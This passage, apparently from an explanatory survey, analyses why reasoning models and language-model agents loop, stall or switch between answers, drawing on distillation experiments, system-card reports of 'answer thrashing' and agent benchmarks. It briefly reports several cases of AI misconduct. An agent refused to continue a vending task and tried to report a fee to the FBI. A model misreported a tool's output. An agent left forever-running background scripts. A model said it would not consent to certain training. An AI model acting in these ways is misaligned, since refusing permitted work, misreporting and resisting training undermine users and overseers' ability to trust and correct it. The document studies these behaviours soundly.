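Suppose that at some point in a problem, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier step 30% of the time. The right step is one of five, depending on the problem, and the student can't predict which. Going back is easy to learn because it is the same in every problem.

Let q₀ be the student's probability of going back and q₁ to q₅ its probabilities for the five forward steps. Training minimises the average loss:

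−0.3 log q₀ − (0.7/5)(log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃ + log q₄ + log q₅)

The loss is lowest when each option's probability matches how often that option occurs in the training data. This gives 0.3 for going back and 0.14 (0.7/5) for each of the five forward steps. The teacher's most likely action was the right step, but the student's is going back. At temperature zero, the student therefore goes back every time, even though it gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7.

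If the teacher goes back with probability p and the student can't distinguish between n forward steps, the student circles whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. If p is 0.3, three forward steps are enough, because each has a probability of only about 0.23. Going back is then the most likely single step, even though the forward steps are more likely in total. Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but it doesn't require the student to weigh any risks.

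They tested this with a small language model trained from scratch to write routes through a star-shaped graph. A start point leads to a hub, and five paths lead out from the hub, each four steps long. The goal is at the end of one path. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, along with the start and the goal. At every point, the training routes move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The hub is the only place where the model has to choose between paths, because everywhere else there is just one way forward.

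At temperature zero, the model often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, whereas picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. When the paths were two steps long, the model learned to favour the right one and hardly looped. The test graphs were new but came from the same distribution as the training graphs, so distribution shift does not explain the circling.

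In the terms used for the earlier agents, the movement between start and hub is a control failure caused by an error in the policy. The start isn't a rival goal, although the movement might look like hesitation between two destinations.

### Small errors that keep favouring the same plan

A model can also circle when nothing is hard to learn. In another version of the experiment, each training route follows a randomly chosen path from the hub to its end. If the goal isn't there, the route goes back to the start for another attempt. A model that learned perfectly from these routes would give each path a probability of 0.2.

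The trained model came close, with errors of roughly 0.05, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature zero, even a slight preference sent it down the same wrong path again. It followed its most-visited path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. This resembles the corridor agent whose action gap was smaller than its errors. Unlike that agent, which had no memory, a language model can read its whole route so far and could in principle avoid the paths it has already tried.

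The model's tendency to repeat a choice when it returns to the hub can't come only from copying its previous moves. Pipis and colleagues checked this by looking at its second-ranked option, which it never takes at temperature zero. Between consecutive visits to the hub, the top option stayed the same 80% of the time and the second option 60%. If the errors were independent, each figure would be about 20%.

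The researchers removed the loops by changing the training routes. They reduced the probability of every path already tried by 0.1 and divided that probability among the untried paths. At temperature zero, a model trained on these routes never repeated a path and reached the goal almost every time.

The two causes can also combine, and then a model may come to prefer a plan that has already failed. In a graph with ten paths, the training routes took the right path half the time and were otherwise split equally among four of the nine wrong ones, so each of those four had a probability of 0.125. A student that can't tell which path is right, but can recognise a wrong path it has just tried, would give that path 0.125 and divide the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine. Each of those would get about 0.097, making the failed path the student's most likely choice.

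The trained model behaved much as this calculation predicts. At temperature zero, it followed its most-visited path about 17 times on average and reached the goal in only 15% of tests. This could also help explain why the student in the divisibility problem kept returning to an error that its teacher corrected at once.

### Why a higher temperature helps without curing the cause

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. For the student that gives a probability of 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each of the five forward steps, sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

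| Temperature | Chance of going back | Chance of taking the right step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |

Randomness gets the student moving again, but it never makes the right step more likely than the four wrong ones. Even at an extremely high temperature, the student would take the right step only one time in six, compared with 70% for the teacher.

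The graph experiments show the same limit. In a version of the hard task whose training routes sometimes explored wrong paths, the model needed 67.4 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while a perfect learner needed 24.6. In the version where all five paths were equally likely, the model took 29.6 steps and a perfect learner took 29.9, because there was little error left to correct. In the real models, a higher temperature largely stopped the OpenThinker3 students from looping, but they still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

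Loops also become harder to leave the longer they last, so a repeated choice can turn into word-for-word repetition that sustains itself. In two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 as the repetition continued. The researchers reproduced this in the graph task by making one training route in a thousand an endless loop. At a temperature of 0.2, the model then returned from the hub to the start about 34 times on average, up from about 6.

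### Circling in more recent models

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models on 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions, logical paradoxes and route planning. They distinguished loops of repeated statements from loops of repeated digits. Only the statement loops are likely to involve a choice between lines of thought.

| Model | Statement loops | Digit loops |
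|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, with thinking | 4.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with thinking | 0.3% | 4.4% |

Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in Duan and colleagues' figures, statement loops become rarer with size within both the DeepSeek-distilled and Qwen3 families, while digit loops show no such pattern. Combining the two kinds of loop, or comparing models from different families, hides the trend, which may partly explain the disagreement.

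They also found that models circle between ideas before they repeat themselves word for word. They grouped the sentences of a chain of thought by similarity, using the internal activations of a 14-billion-parameter model. The chain began cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varied, so a test for repeated text would miss this stage. These cycles often started when the model had reached an impasse and kept writing "but" and "wait".

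None of these works measured the leading models of late 2026. The two from October 2026, *ARBOR* and *SteadyThought*, tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models from 2025 and used newer models only to analyse or judge the responses. The low rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 suggest that statement loops were already rare in the strongest models of 2025, even on problems chosen to cause them. There are no comparable figures for how often those two models abandon a good line of thought too early.

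## Claude's oscillation between two answers during training

A reasoning model can also go back and forth between two answers although its own reasoning supports only one of them. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing". Anthropic found it in transcripts from the model's training and had seen it earlier in Claude Opus 4.5.

In the published example, the model has to find the area S of a triangle and reaches the equation −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model first writes 48, with a tick beside it. It then checks the multiplication, confirms that S is 24, and states the final answer as 48. It complains that it keeps writing 48 by accident, then writes 48 again. Several corrections later, it suggests that a demon has possessed it. It ends by deriving 24 once more and then putting 48 in the box for the final answer.

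In the excerpt, the model gets 24 both times it writes out the multiplication. When it states the answer without working, it mostly writes 48, and the exceptions come right after it has rejected 48. This pattern is only suggestive because Anthropic selected and shortened the transcript, but it fits the cause Anthropic proposes.

### A wrong label in training

In this part of its training, the model earned reward for answers that matched a stored label. The label for the triangle problem was wrong, so 48 earned more reward than the correct answer, 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and suggests that the model had memorised the rewarded answer, which then conflicted with its correct reasoning.

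A wrong label can create two competing influences on a model because most other labels are right. The other problems reward the model for calculating carefully and reporting the result, which for the triangle problem is 24, but the triangle problem itself rewards 48. A model can do well on all the problems by calculating in general and storing 48 as an exception for this one.

Training may also have strengthened the thrashing. A response that derives 24, wavers between the two answers and ends on 48 earns the higher reward, and reinforcement learning makes the whole response more likely, including the wavering. Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

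The maze network's two tendencies rarely conflicted in training, but the conflict over the triangle problem arose during training, after the model had already encountered that problem, so it doesn't count as goal misgeneralization.

A conflict over a single number can fill a long transcript. Suppose the memorised answer adds 3 to the logit of 48, while the reasoning adds 5 to the logit of 24 just after a written-out multiplication but only 1 when the model states its answer. If 48 and 24 are the only candidates, the model writes 48 about 12% of the time after the multiplication and 88% of the time when it states its answer. If it detects every wrong answer and tries again, it needs about eight attempts on average to give 24 as its answer. If the memorised answer added 5, it would need about 56.

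These strengths are invented, but they show that thrashing depends on checking as well as on the conflict, since a model that never checked its work would write 48 once and stop.

### Tracing the 48 back to the problem

The transcript alone doesn't show where the 48 comes from. Doubling 12 one time too many gives 48, so the model might have made an arithmetic error and then copied it. Anthropic used two methods to look for another source inside the network.

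The first was an attribution graph. Researchers can train a second network to break down a language model's activations into "features", patterns that each tend to appear with a particular concept or to promote a particular output. An attribution graph estimates how strongly the features active on one transcript influence one another and the next token. Researchers can follow the strongest links back from a word the model wrote to see what led to it.

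Anthropic traced the model's answer of "48" back to a feature it calls "say 48", which was already active during the problem statement, before the model had begun to calculate. If a calculation error had produced the number, we would expect the trace to lead back to the calculation instead.

The second method was an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes their content in plain language. Anthropic made its oracle by further training an early version of Opus 4.6. In a demonstration, Anthropic gave the oracle the activations from the end of "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a line from a rhyming couplet. The oracle wrote that the next line would probably mention a rabbit, although the word hadn't appeared yet. For a token in the triangle problem, the oracle described a classic geometry problem and added that "the standard answer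 is 48".

Both results support the idea that the model had memorised 48, and a slip halfway through the working would explain neither. But they concern only one transcript, and the published excerpt leaves out the triangle problem, so readers can't check whether 48 appears in it for some other reason.

The oracle's description may also draw on what the oracle learned in training. The oracle began as an early version of the same model, and if that version had already trained on the triangle problem, the oracle could have identified the problem from the activations and supplied the answer itself. This would still suggest training had linked the problem to 48, but it would be weaker evidence that the activations contained the number.

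Switching off the "say 48" feature would be a more direct test, but Anthropic reports no such experiment. In the maze network, subtracting the cheese vector let the mouse pursue its other goal. If the memorised answer causes the thrashing, suppressing the feature should similarly let Opus 4.6 write 24 and stop.

One transcript also can't show how common this cause is. Anthropic says it "often" found wrong labels behind the thrashing, but doesn't give the share of thrashing cases that involved a wrong label or the share of mislabelled problems that led to thrashing. If most mislabelled problems taught the model to give the wrong answer without thrashing, a wrong label alone wouldn't explain the thrashing.

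### Competition without oscillation

Anthropic used the same method on a case in which two influences competed but the model didn't go back and forth. A software tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 reported that it had returned 491. The attribution graph showed that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question. One mechanism drew on the tool's output and promoted 492, while a stronger one drew on the earlier calculation and promoted 491.

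After the model wrote 491, its activations included features associated with mistakes and deception. When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?". The model seems to have registered the mismatch, but it didn't return to the question. Competing influences produce thrashing only if the model also reopens the question and the same influence determines the answer again.

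### Variable names and empty lists

Anthropic later found the same behaviour in training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview and revised its explanation. The model also thrashed on things like variable names in code, which are not answers to a problem, so wrong labels were not always the cause. Anthropic now suggests that memorised sequences of any kind can cause the behaviour.

*Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, describes the model trying to type "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly producing "UseFieldNameByDefault" and remarking that it can't help itself. In a numerical example, it keeps writing 81.0 milliwatts although its reasoning points to 405 or 810. Because 81.0 and 810 have the same digits, a common sequence of digits might be enough to cause the error, without a stored answer to the whole problem.

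In most episodes, the model recovers and either completes its task or gives the correct output in the text meant for the user. Occasionally it gives up trying to overcome the wrong output and returns an empty answer, such as an empty list. The triangle transcript instead ended with the wrong answer in the box.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and that it was about 70% less common during the training of Mythos Preview than during that of Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Anthropic doesn't attribute the drop to a particular change, such as correcting labels.

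All these cases come from training. Anthropic saw no such distressed thrashing in an ordinary pre-release pilot of Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect it to be common in deployment for either model. That is plausible if the cause is a memorised answer to a particular training problem, since users will seldom pose exactly that problem. Memorised variable names could turn up more widely. The absence of cases in the pilot is weak evidence on its own, because at a rate of 0.03%, 1,000 conversations would contain no cases 74% of the time.

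### What is in conflict

The triangle transcript gives some evidence against a conflict of goals, in which the model wants both the reward for 48 and the correct answer. The model keeps deriving 24 and treats 48 as a mistake, whereas a model set on earning the reward could write 48 without arguing, or invent a calculation that leads to it. This doesn't rule out a goal, because a model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of what drives it. But the variable names make a goal less likely as a general explanation, since it is hard to see what goal typing the wrong variable name would serve.

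Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. The model noted that 2/5 used more of the information in the problem, while 1/3 made the problem well posed. It put the odds at about 50-50, or perhaps 55-45, and switched between them 30 times before committing to an answer.

This is close to a value tie, since the model's reasons for the two answers are almost equally strong and a small change in emphasis can reverse its choice. A tie-breaking rule would have ended the episode sooner, much as a coin toss would for an agent midway between two equal rewards. Such a rule wouldn't have helped with the triangle problem, because the model had already settled on 24 and still wrote 48.

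In a transcript published by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide which addresses a program should treat as belonging to the local machine. It chose a short list, added another kind of address, and later removed it. In the excerpt, it declares its choice final four times and ends with the list it started from. Anthropic reports no memorised answer in this case, and the model could write either version without difficulty but didn't stick to its choice.

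The triangle case is best described as a conflict between what the model can work out and what it habitually writes. The oracle's description complicates this a little, because "the standard answer is 48" sounds like a stored fact, and someone who remembered seeing 48 in an answer key might reasonably doubt a calculation that gave 24. But in the excerpt, the stored answer affects what the model writes even though the model never cites such a memory as a reason to doubt its working.

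Thrashing therefore combines competing influences with control failure. Two learned tendencies push towards different outputs, so the model can't reliably carry out a choice it has already made. The looping student models repeated an easy step because they had never learned to predict the right one, whereas Opus 4.6 finds the right answer several times.

Later system cards measure a broader behaviour called sustained uncertainty, which would include the probability and programming examples. In the Opus 5 card, a transcript counts if the model commits to an answer and then changes it at least ten times. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 did this in more than 10% of sampled transcripts, about a thousand times the estimated rate of thrashing in Mythos Preview. The samples and models differ, but most sustained uncertainty evidently isn't thrashing, and a long thrashing episode could also count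 as sustained uncertainty. Changes in this measure are therefore weak evidence of whether thrashing has become rarer.

The rate in Opus 4.8 fell by the end of training. Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for expressing uncertainty, so it believes the uncertainty itself declined, not just its expression. In Opus 5, the rate never exceeded 4%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports that this model had the lowest rate of any in its comparison.

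### Signs of distress

Anthropic checked whether anything inside Opus 4.6 matched the capital letters and cries of frustration in the triangle transcript. A feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Anthropic estimates that it was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of training episodes, roughly 15 times the apparent rate of thrashing, so it can't be used to detect thrashing.

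Another feature, associated with frustration, was active in some thrashing episodes and also when the model got stuck on an integral. Its algebra reduced to I = I, which is true but useless. In that case, the model had no second answer to switch to.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged activations over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those of "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and recovered over the same period. The timing suggests that these changes were more a response to the error than a cause of it, although the negative states might still help sustain the thrashing. Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.8 card that these measurements can also reflect the wording of the text. A passage full of angry complaints might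 therefore produce a similar pattern.

Frustration and switching between answers are related, but one can occur without the other. In Mythos 5.1, responses with repeated reversals were three to five times as likely to express distress. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports frequent bursts of frustration without a raised level of sustained uncertainty. Anthropic was still unsure of the root cause of either behaviour. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes only about 1% of expressed distress to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were hard or hard to verify. Fixing faulty tasks would therefore reduce distress only slightly, though it could still prevent some of the switching.

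Anthropic treats thrashing as a possible welfare concern, though it says it doesn't know whether or how far welfare applies to Claude. In interviews before release, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as an unusually plausible source of bad experience, if it has experiences, because it involves "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's perspective. It had also shown some of the interviewed instances drafts of the system card, so their answers may partly reflect Anthropic's own account. In later interviews, Opus 4.8 said it would not consent to training on tasks known to be broken if they might cause it distress or change its values.

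## Language-model agents that stall on long tasks

Answer thrashing happens within a single response, but a language model working as an agent writes many responses in sequence and can stall for hours. A program sends the model instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open a file or send an email. The program runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends the record back. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit.

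The model doesn't change during the task, so only the record carries information from one step to the next, unless the developer adds a notebook or database the model can write to. An accurate record helps the model avoid approaches that have already failed, but errors and repetition in the record can mislead the model.

### Old actions and false beliefs in the record

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. Zhang's program replaced the list of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns, and condensed those summaries every 1,000 turns. When the record grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from it instead of making new plans. The model accepts more than a million tokens, so the record still fit. Google calls the observation anecdotal and gives no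 count of the repeats.

Other stalls came from a false belief. In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake he wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original game. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. Google calls it "context poisoning" when such an error spreads through the model's goals and summaries, so that the model keeps rereading it as fact. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, but it sometimes caused such fixations itself. In the next run, Gemini was instructed to play as a complete newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game, which seems to have prevented several of these errors.

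The agent searching for tea had one target and stayed with it for too long, though its search looks aimless. Counting revisited places would flag this as a stall, but counting switches between targets would not.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on a long task made of easy steps. The model runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. It sees the latest 30,000 tokens of the record and can save notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

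Most failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the model tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, it pursued some other explanation instead of checking again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. It then refused to carry on for hundreds of messages.

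In its worst run, o3-mini wrote that it was moving to the next day but typed the tool's name as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. It went about 1,300 messages without calling any tool. This is a clear control failure, because the model kept choosing an action it could take and never carried it out.

A full memory doesn't explain these stalls. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days, on average, after its record had reached the 30,000-token limit, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its record would have reached it. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the record reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. The record's contents, such as a false belief about a delivery, probably mattered more than its length.

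Backlund and Petersson also tried removing the daily fee. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, and it often just kept waiting for the next day. This loosely resembles the undiscounted corridor, where an agent loses nothing by delaying.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, describes Vending-Bench 2, a successor that lasts a simulated year. The paper also points out that final results alone show little about why agents fail. A higher balance would be weak evidence that newer models no longer stall, because an agent could earn more and still waste weeks.

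### Planning instead of acting

An agent can also stall by making plans that it doesn't carry out. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, looked for this in 19 models working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from the environment. It took three forms. In "analysis paralysis", the model writes ever more elaborate plans and makes little progress. In "rogue actions", it issues several dependent commands at once without waiting for the results. In "premature disengagement", it stops based on its own prediction of the outcome, without checking.

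Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each transcript, without being told whether the repair had worked, and scored it for overthinking from 0 to 10. Its scores agreed closely with four experts' scores on a sample of 20 transcripts. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Models with higher scores repaired fewer faults. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among the others.

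These figures are weak evidence that paralysis causes failure. The score combines all three forms, two of which involve acting or stopping too soon. A weak model may also plan badly but fail for unrelated reasons.

Comparing attempts by the same model avoids the second problem. OpenAI's o1, set to low reasoning effort, repaired 21.0% of the faults. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each fault and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it repaired 27.3%. Choosing at random would have left the rate at about 21%, so the score helps predict which attempt will succeed. But the judge may have picked up signs other than overthinking that an attempt was going badly.

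o1 overthought slightly less, in this sense, at a high level of reasoning than at a low one, with average scores of 2.4 and 2.8. Changing how it called tools had a larger effect. When o1 used its built-in format for tool calls instead of writing them out in text, its average score fell from 2.4 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. On a separate test of tool use, the same change raised success only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement. Some of the apparent paralysis may still have come from difficulty with the tool-calling interface.

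The Sokoban network benefited from pacing because the whole puzzle was in view and the network only needed time to compute. An agent repairing software often lacks a fact that it can get only by running a test. Until it runs the test, it has to guess that fact, and a longer plan only adds more guesses that depend on the first.

A milder reluctance to act still appears in a model from late 2026. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested GPT-6.1 on simulated customer-service conversations. When the correct next step was a tool call, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 wrote to the customer instead in 16.7% of cases, compared with 2.8% to 7.0% for four other systems. In another 5.3%, GPT-6.1 looked up information again before acting. These two behaviors accounted for 80% of its errors on this test.

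It is less clear whether they are faults. The test's correct answers came from conversations that had ended well, so an extra check counts as an error even if it does no harm. GPT-6.1 was also more accurate than the other four when the right step was to reply. Because each question covered a single step, the results don't show whether the model would have acted on its next turn or delayed again.

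### Knowing the better action and not taking it

An agent may also work out the better action and then take a different one. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and measures it in Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, on a task where the model repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. UCB, a standard method, scores each option by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for options the agent has seldom tried. The agent then picks the option with the highest score.

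Gemma2 had to write out the method, calculate the scores and then choose. "Knowing" was measured by comparing its scores with the true ones, and "doing" by checking which option it picked. A choice counted as greedy if it was the best of the options already tried but an untried one had a higher score. An agent that always chooses this way never finds out whether something better exists. It commits too firmly to what it has tried, so a gap between knowing and doing need not cause wavering.

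Li and colleagues looked for a similar gap in 17 fast systems and used GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, for comparison. Most of the fast systems are "System One" models, which score a list of possible actions in a single pass and write no reasoning. In each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked every system for the next action and separately asked it factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered all the factual questions correctly.

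The questions might have missed a fact that the decision depended on. To rule this out, the researchers built 1,200 situations in which a few facts settle the answer. Each situation has four ordered rules, and the agent must apply the first one whose condition holds. Jev, a widely used System One model, chose correctly every time when it received only a list of the facts. When it had to find the same facts in a step-by-step record, it chose correctly 79% of the time, although it still answered direct questions about them almost perfectly.

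In 125 of its 251 errors, Jev applied a later rule whose condition was also true, and in 103 it acted on a true fact unrelated to the rules. With Jev's own answers added to the record, its accuracy rose to 97%. The model could extract the information it needed but hadn't used all of it to choose.

The gap is much smaller in GPT-6.1. It chose correctly in 93% of these situations when given the record and in all of them when given the list of facts. It had all the relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors, so most of its errors came from misreading the record. In the larger test, 85% of its errors followed correct reading, but many of these were actions that were also optimal and that the answer key had omitted. In three sets of simulated games, this was true of 34%, 64% and 96% of such cases.

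### What it takes to end a loop

*Stop Going in Circles* tested Jev on whole tasks in three kinds of text game, with a limit of 100 actions per task. In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave, but it put the tomato in without cooling it first. It then examined the closed microwave, opened it, saw the tomato and closed it, and repeated these steps until it ran out of actions.

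The researchers added a rule that gives a language model control for at most two actions whenever Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed state. In the microwave task, the language model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev then finished the task at step 34.

The table compares the share of tasks solved. The last two rows are averages over seven language models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.

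| Who chooses the actions | Household tasks | Finding a route | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, replacing repeats with its next-best action | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with brief help when it repeats itself | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| A language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Repeating actions was a reliable sign of failure. In the route-finding tasks, Jev alone solved all 36 in which it never took the same action three times in the same state, but only 3 of the other 64.

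Replacing repeated actions with Jev's next-best action cut surplus repeats in the route-finding tasks from 5,462 to 42, yet Jev still failed 38% of the tasks. With help from the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Jev made more surplus repeats (282) but solved 97% of the tasks. Repetition therefore seems to be largely a symptom, and the agent needs a useful next step as well as a way out of the loop.

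Li and colleagues' results suggest that Jev has trouble working out the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance. In 644 situations from the same household game, they gave Jev extra information before it chose. Adding the facts a planner would need, such as where each object was, raised its accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, while stating the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3 points. When Jev had to name the sub-goal itself, it was right only 66.8% of the time.

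A second goal is unlikely to explain why Jev kept opening and closing the microwave door, even though this looks like alternating between two plans. Jev had only one task, and neither action brought it closer to cooling the tomato. Missing memory isn't the cause either, because Jev received its full history at every step.

The timing of the help also seems to matter. The researchers tested this by having a language model step in at random, for about the same total number of actions. With random help, Jev solved 74% of the route-finding tasks and 75% of the cooking games, compared with 99% and 86% when repetition triggered the help. But random help came one action at a time, while triggered help lasted for up to two actions in a row, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

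Helping an agent only after it starts looping can be too late. GPT-6-Astra solved all 100 cooking games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it stepped in to help Jev. In each of the 17 failures, Jev had already done something irreversible, such as ruining an ingredient.

When they had full control, the seven language models solved 82% to 100% of the tasks in each game, so persistent circling must be uncommon in these games. The tasks are far shorter than a vending-machine run or a game of *Pokémon*, so the results don't show how the same models behave over thousands of steps.

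### Loops that the software allows

A stalled model can continue only as long as the surrounding program keeps calling it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. Their analysis tool flagged 74 possible cases, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

A quarter of the confirmed cases were retries. In one project, a program asks a model for a plan and tries to convert the reply into a fixed format. If this fails, the program discards the error and asks again, with no limit on the number of attempts. In another, the program's loop ends only when the model stops requesting web searches. Even where a limit exists, it may not prevent this, because a cap on the number of turns within one call to an agent won't stop an outer loop that keeps calling the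 agent.

In the retry loop, the model may produce a sensible plan every time, only for the program to reject each one because of a misplaced bracket. This isn't indecision, but counting repeated calls can't distinguish it from a model that keeps switching plans, so an observer also has to check what the program did with each reply.

Hou and colleagues found these loops by reading code, so they showed that the loops can happen but did not measure how often they do. A model that always returned a valid plan would never trigger the retry loop, so better models should make such loops rarer even without repairs to the code. The 47 projects are under 1% of those examined, though the tool may have missed others.

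An agent can also get stuck because of the software it acts through. In Gemini's *Pokémon* game, a slope keeps pushing the player downhill, and Zhang's program waited too long between button presses for the model to walk off two of the squares. Gemini landed on one of them and tried one method after another for four hours before it used a flying move to leave. It had good reason to abandon each earlier method, because none of them could have worked, though the repeated changes of plan could look like indecision.

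### Loops between deployed agents

Loops could become more expensive when agents run around the clock and can message each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own email accounts, chat access and virtual machines for two weeks. They then tried four times to draw two of the agents, Ash and Flux, into endless loops. Both agents used the open model Kimi K2.5.

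A researcher first asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes and stopped correctly. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would create a new change. Instead of running the loop itself, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.

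In the third attempt, the two agents discussed their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

Only the fourth attempt produced a long exchange. A researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a further question. The agents continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. This is poor evidence of a spontaneous loop, since they were following an instruction with no end point. They also designed a system for coordinating their work, so the conversation wasn't an unproductive stall.

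The experiment began with a false alarm in which some of the agents appeared to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner shut down one of them, Flux. Shapira and colleagues later found that, every few messages, a person had been prompting the agents to write more. A transcript of repeated replies doesn't show whether the agents would have stopped if left alone.

### Agents with conflicting goals

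In most of these stalls, the agent has a single goal it can't reach, or it has no useful next step. The closest parallel to the maze network would be an agent with two goals that call for different actions.

Google describes a similar problem in Gemini's *Pokémon* game, which it calls a "topological trap". The exit from a maze seems close, but the only route to it first leads away. In one puzzle, the player has to go the long way round to reach the correct staircase, which lies to the south. The pull of the nearby exit competes with the detour. A separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the puzzle and asked to plan the whole route, solved it at the first attempt. The model could therefore find the route, but it had trouble doing so step by step within a long game. However, heading for the exit and taking the detour both serve the same goal, and Google doesn't report how often the player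 turned back.

Li and colleagues' rule-based situations give better evidence of competition. Some facts in each record pointed to a plausible action that the rules didn't call for. When the researchers removed these distracting facts, the accuracy of one fast system, Clef, rose by 33 percentage points to 92.4%. Removing one influence let the system follow the other, much as subtracting the cheese vector let the mouse go to the corner. But each test involved only one action, so it couldn't show whether Clef would have alternated between the two actions over several steps.

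Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied conflicting goals over longer periods in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They gave an agent a goal in its instructions and then pressured it to pursue competing ones. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model they tested drifted to some degree. Drift was associated with models becoming more likely to continue patterns in the record as the record grew, which resembles Gemini's habit of repeating old actions.

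Drift, a move away from the original goal, could take several forms. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases, 50 for its original goal and 50 for a competing one. It may have switched goals once, halfway through, or alternated between them the whole time. It may also have blended the two goals by choosing a mixed set of purchases from the start. All three patterns would give an overall adherence score of 50%, so only the order of the actions and the agent's responses to changes in its situation can help distinguish them.

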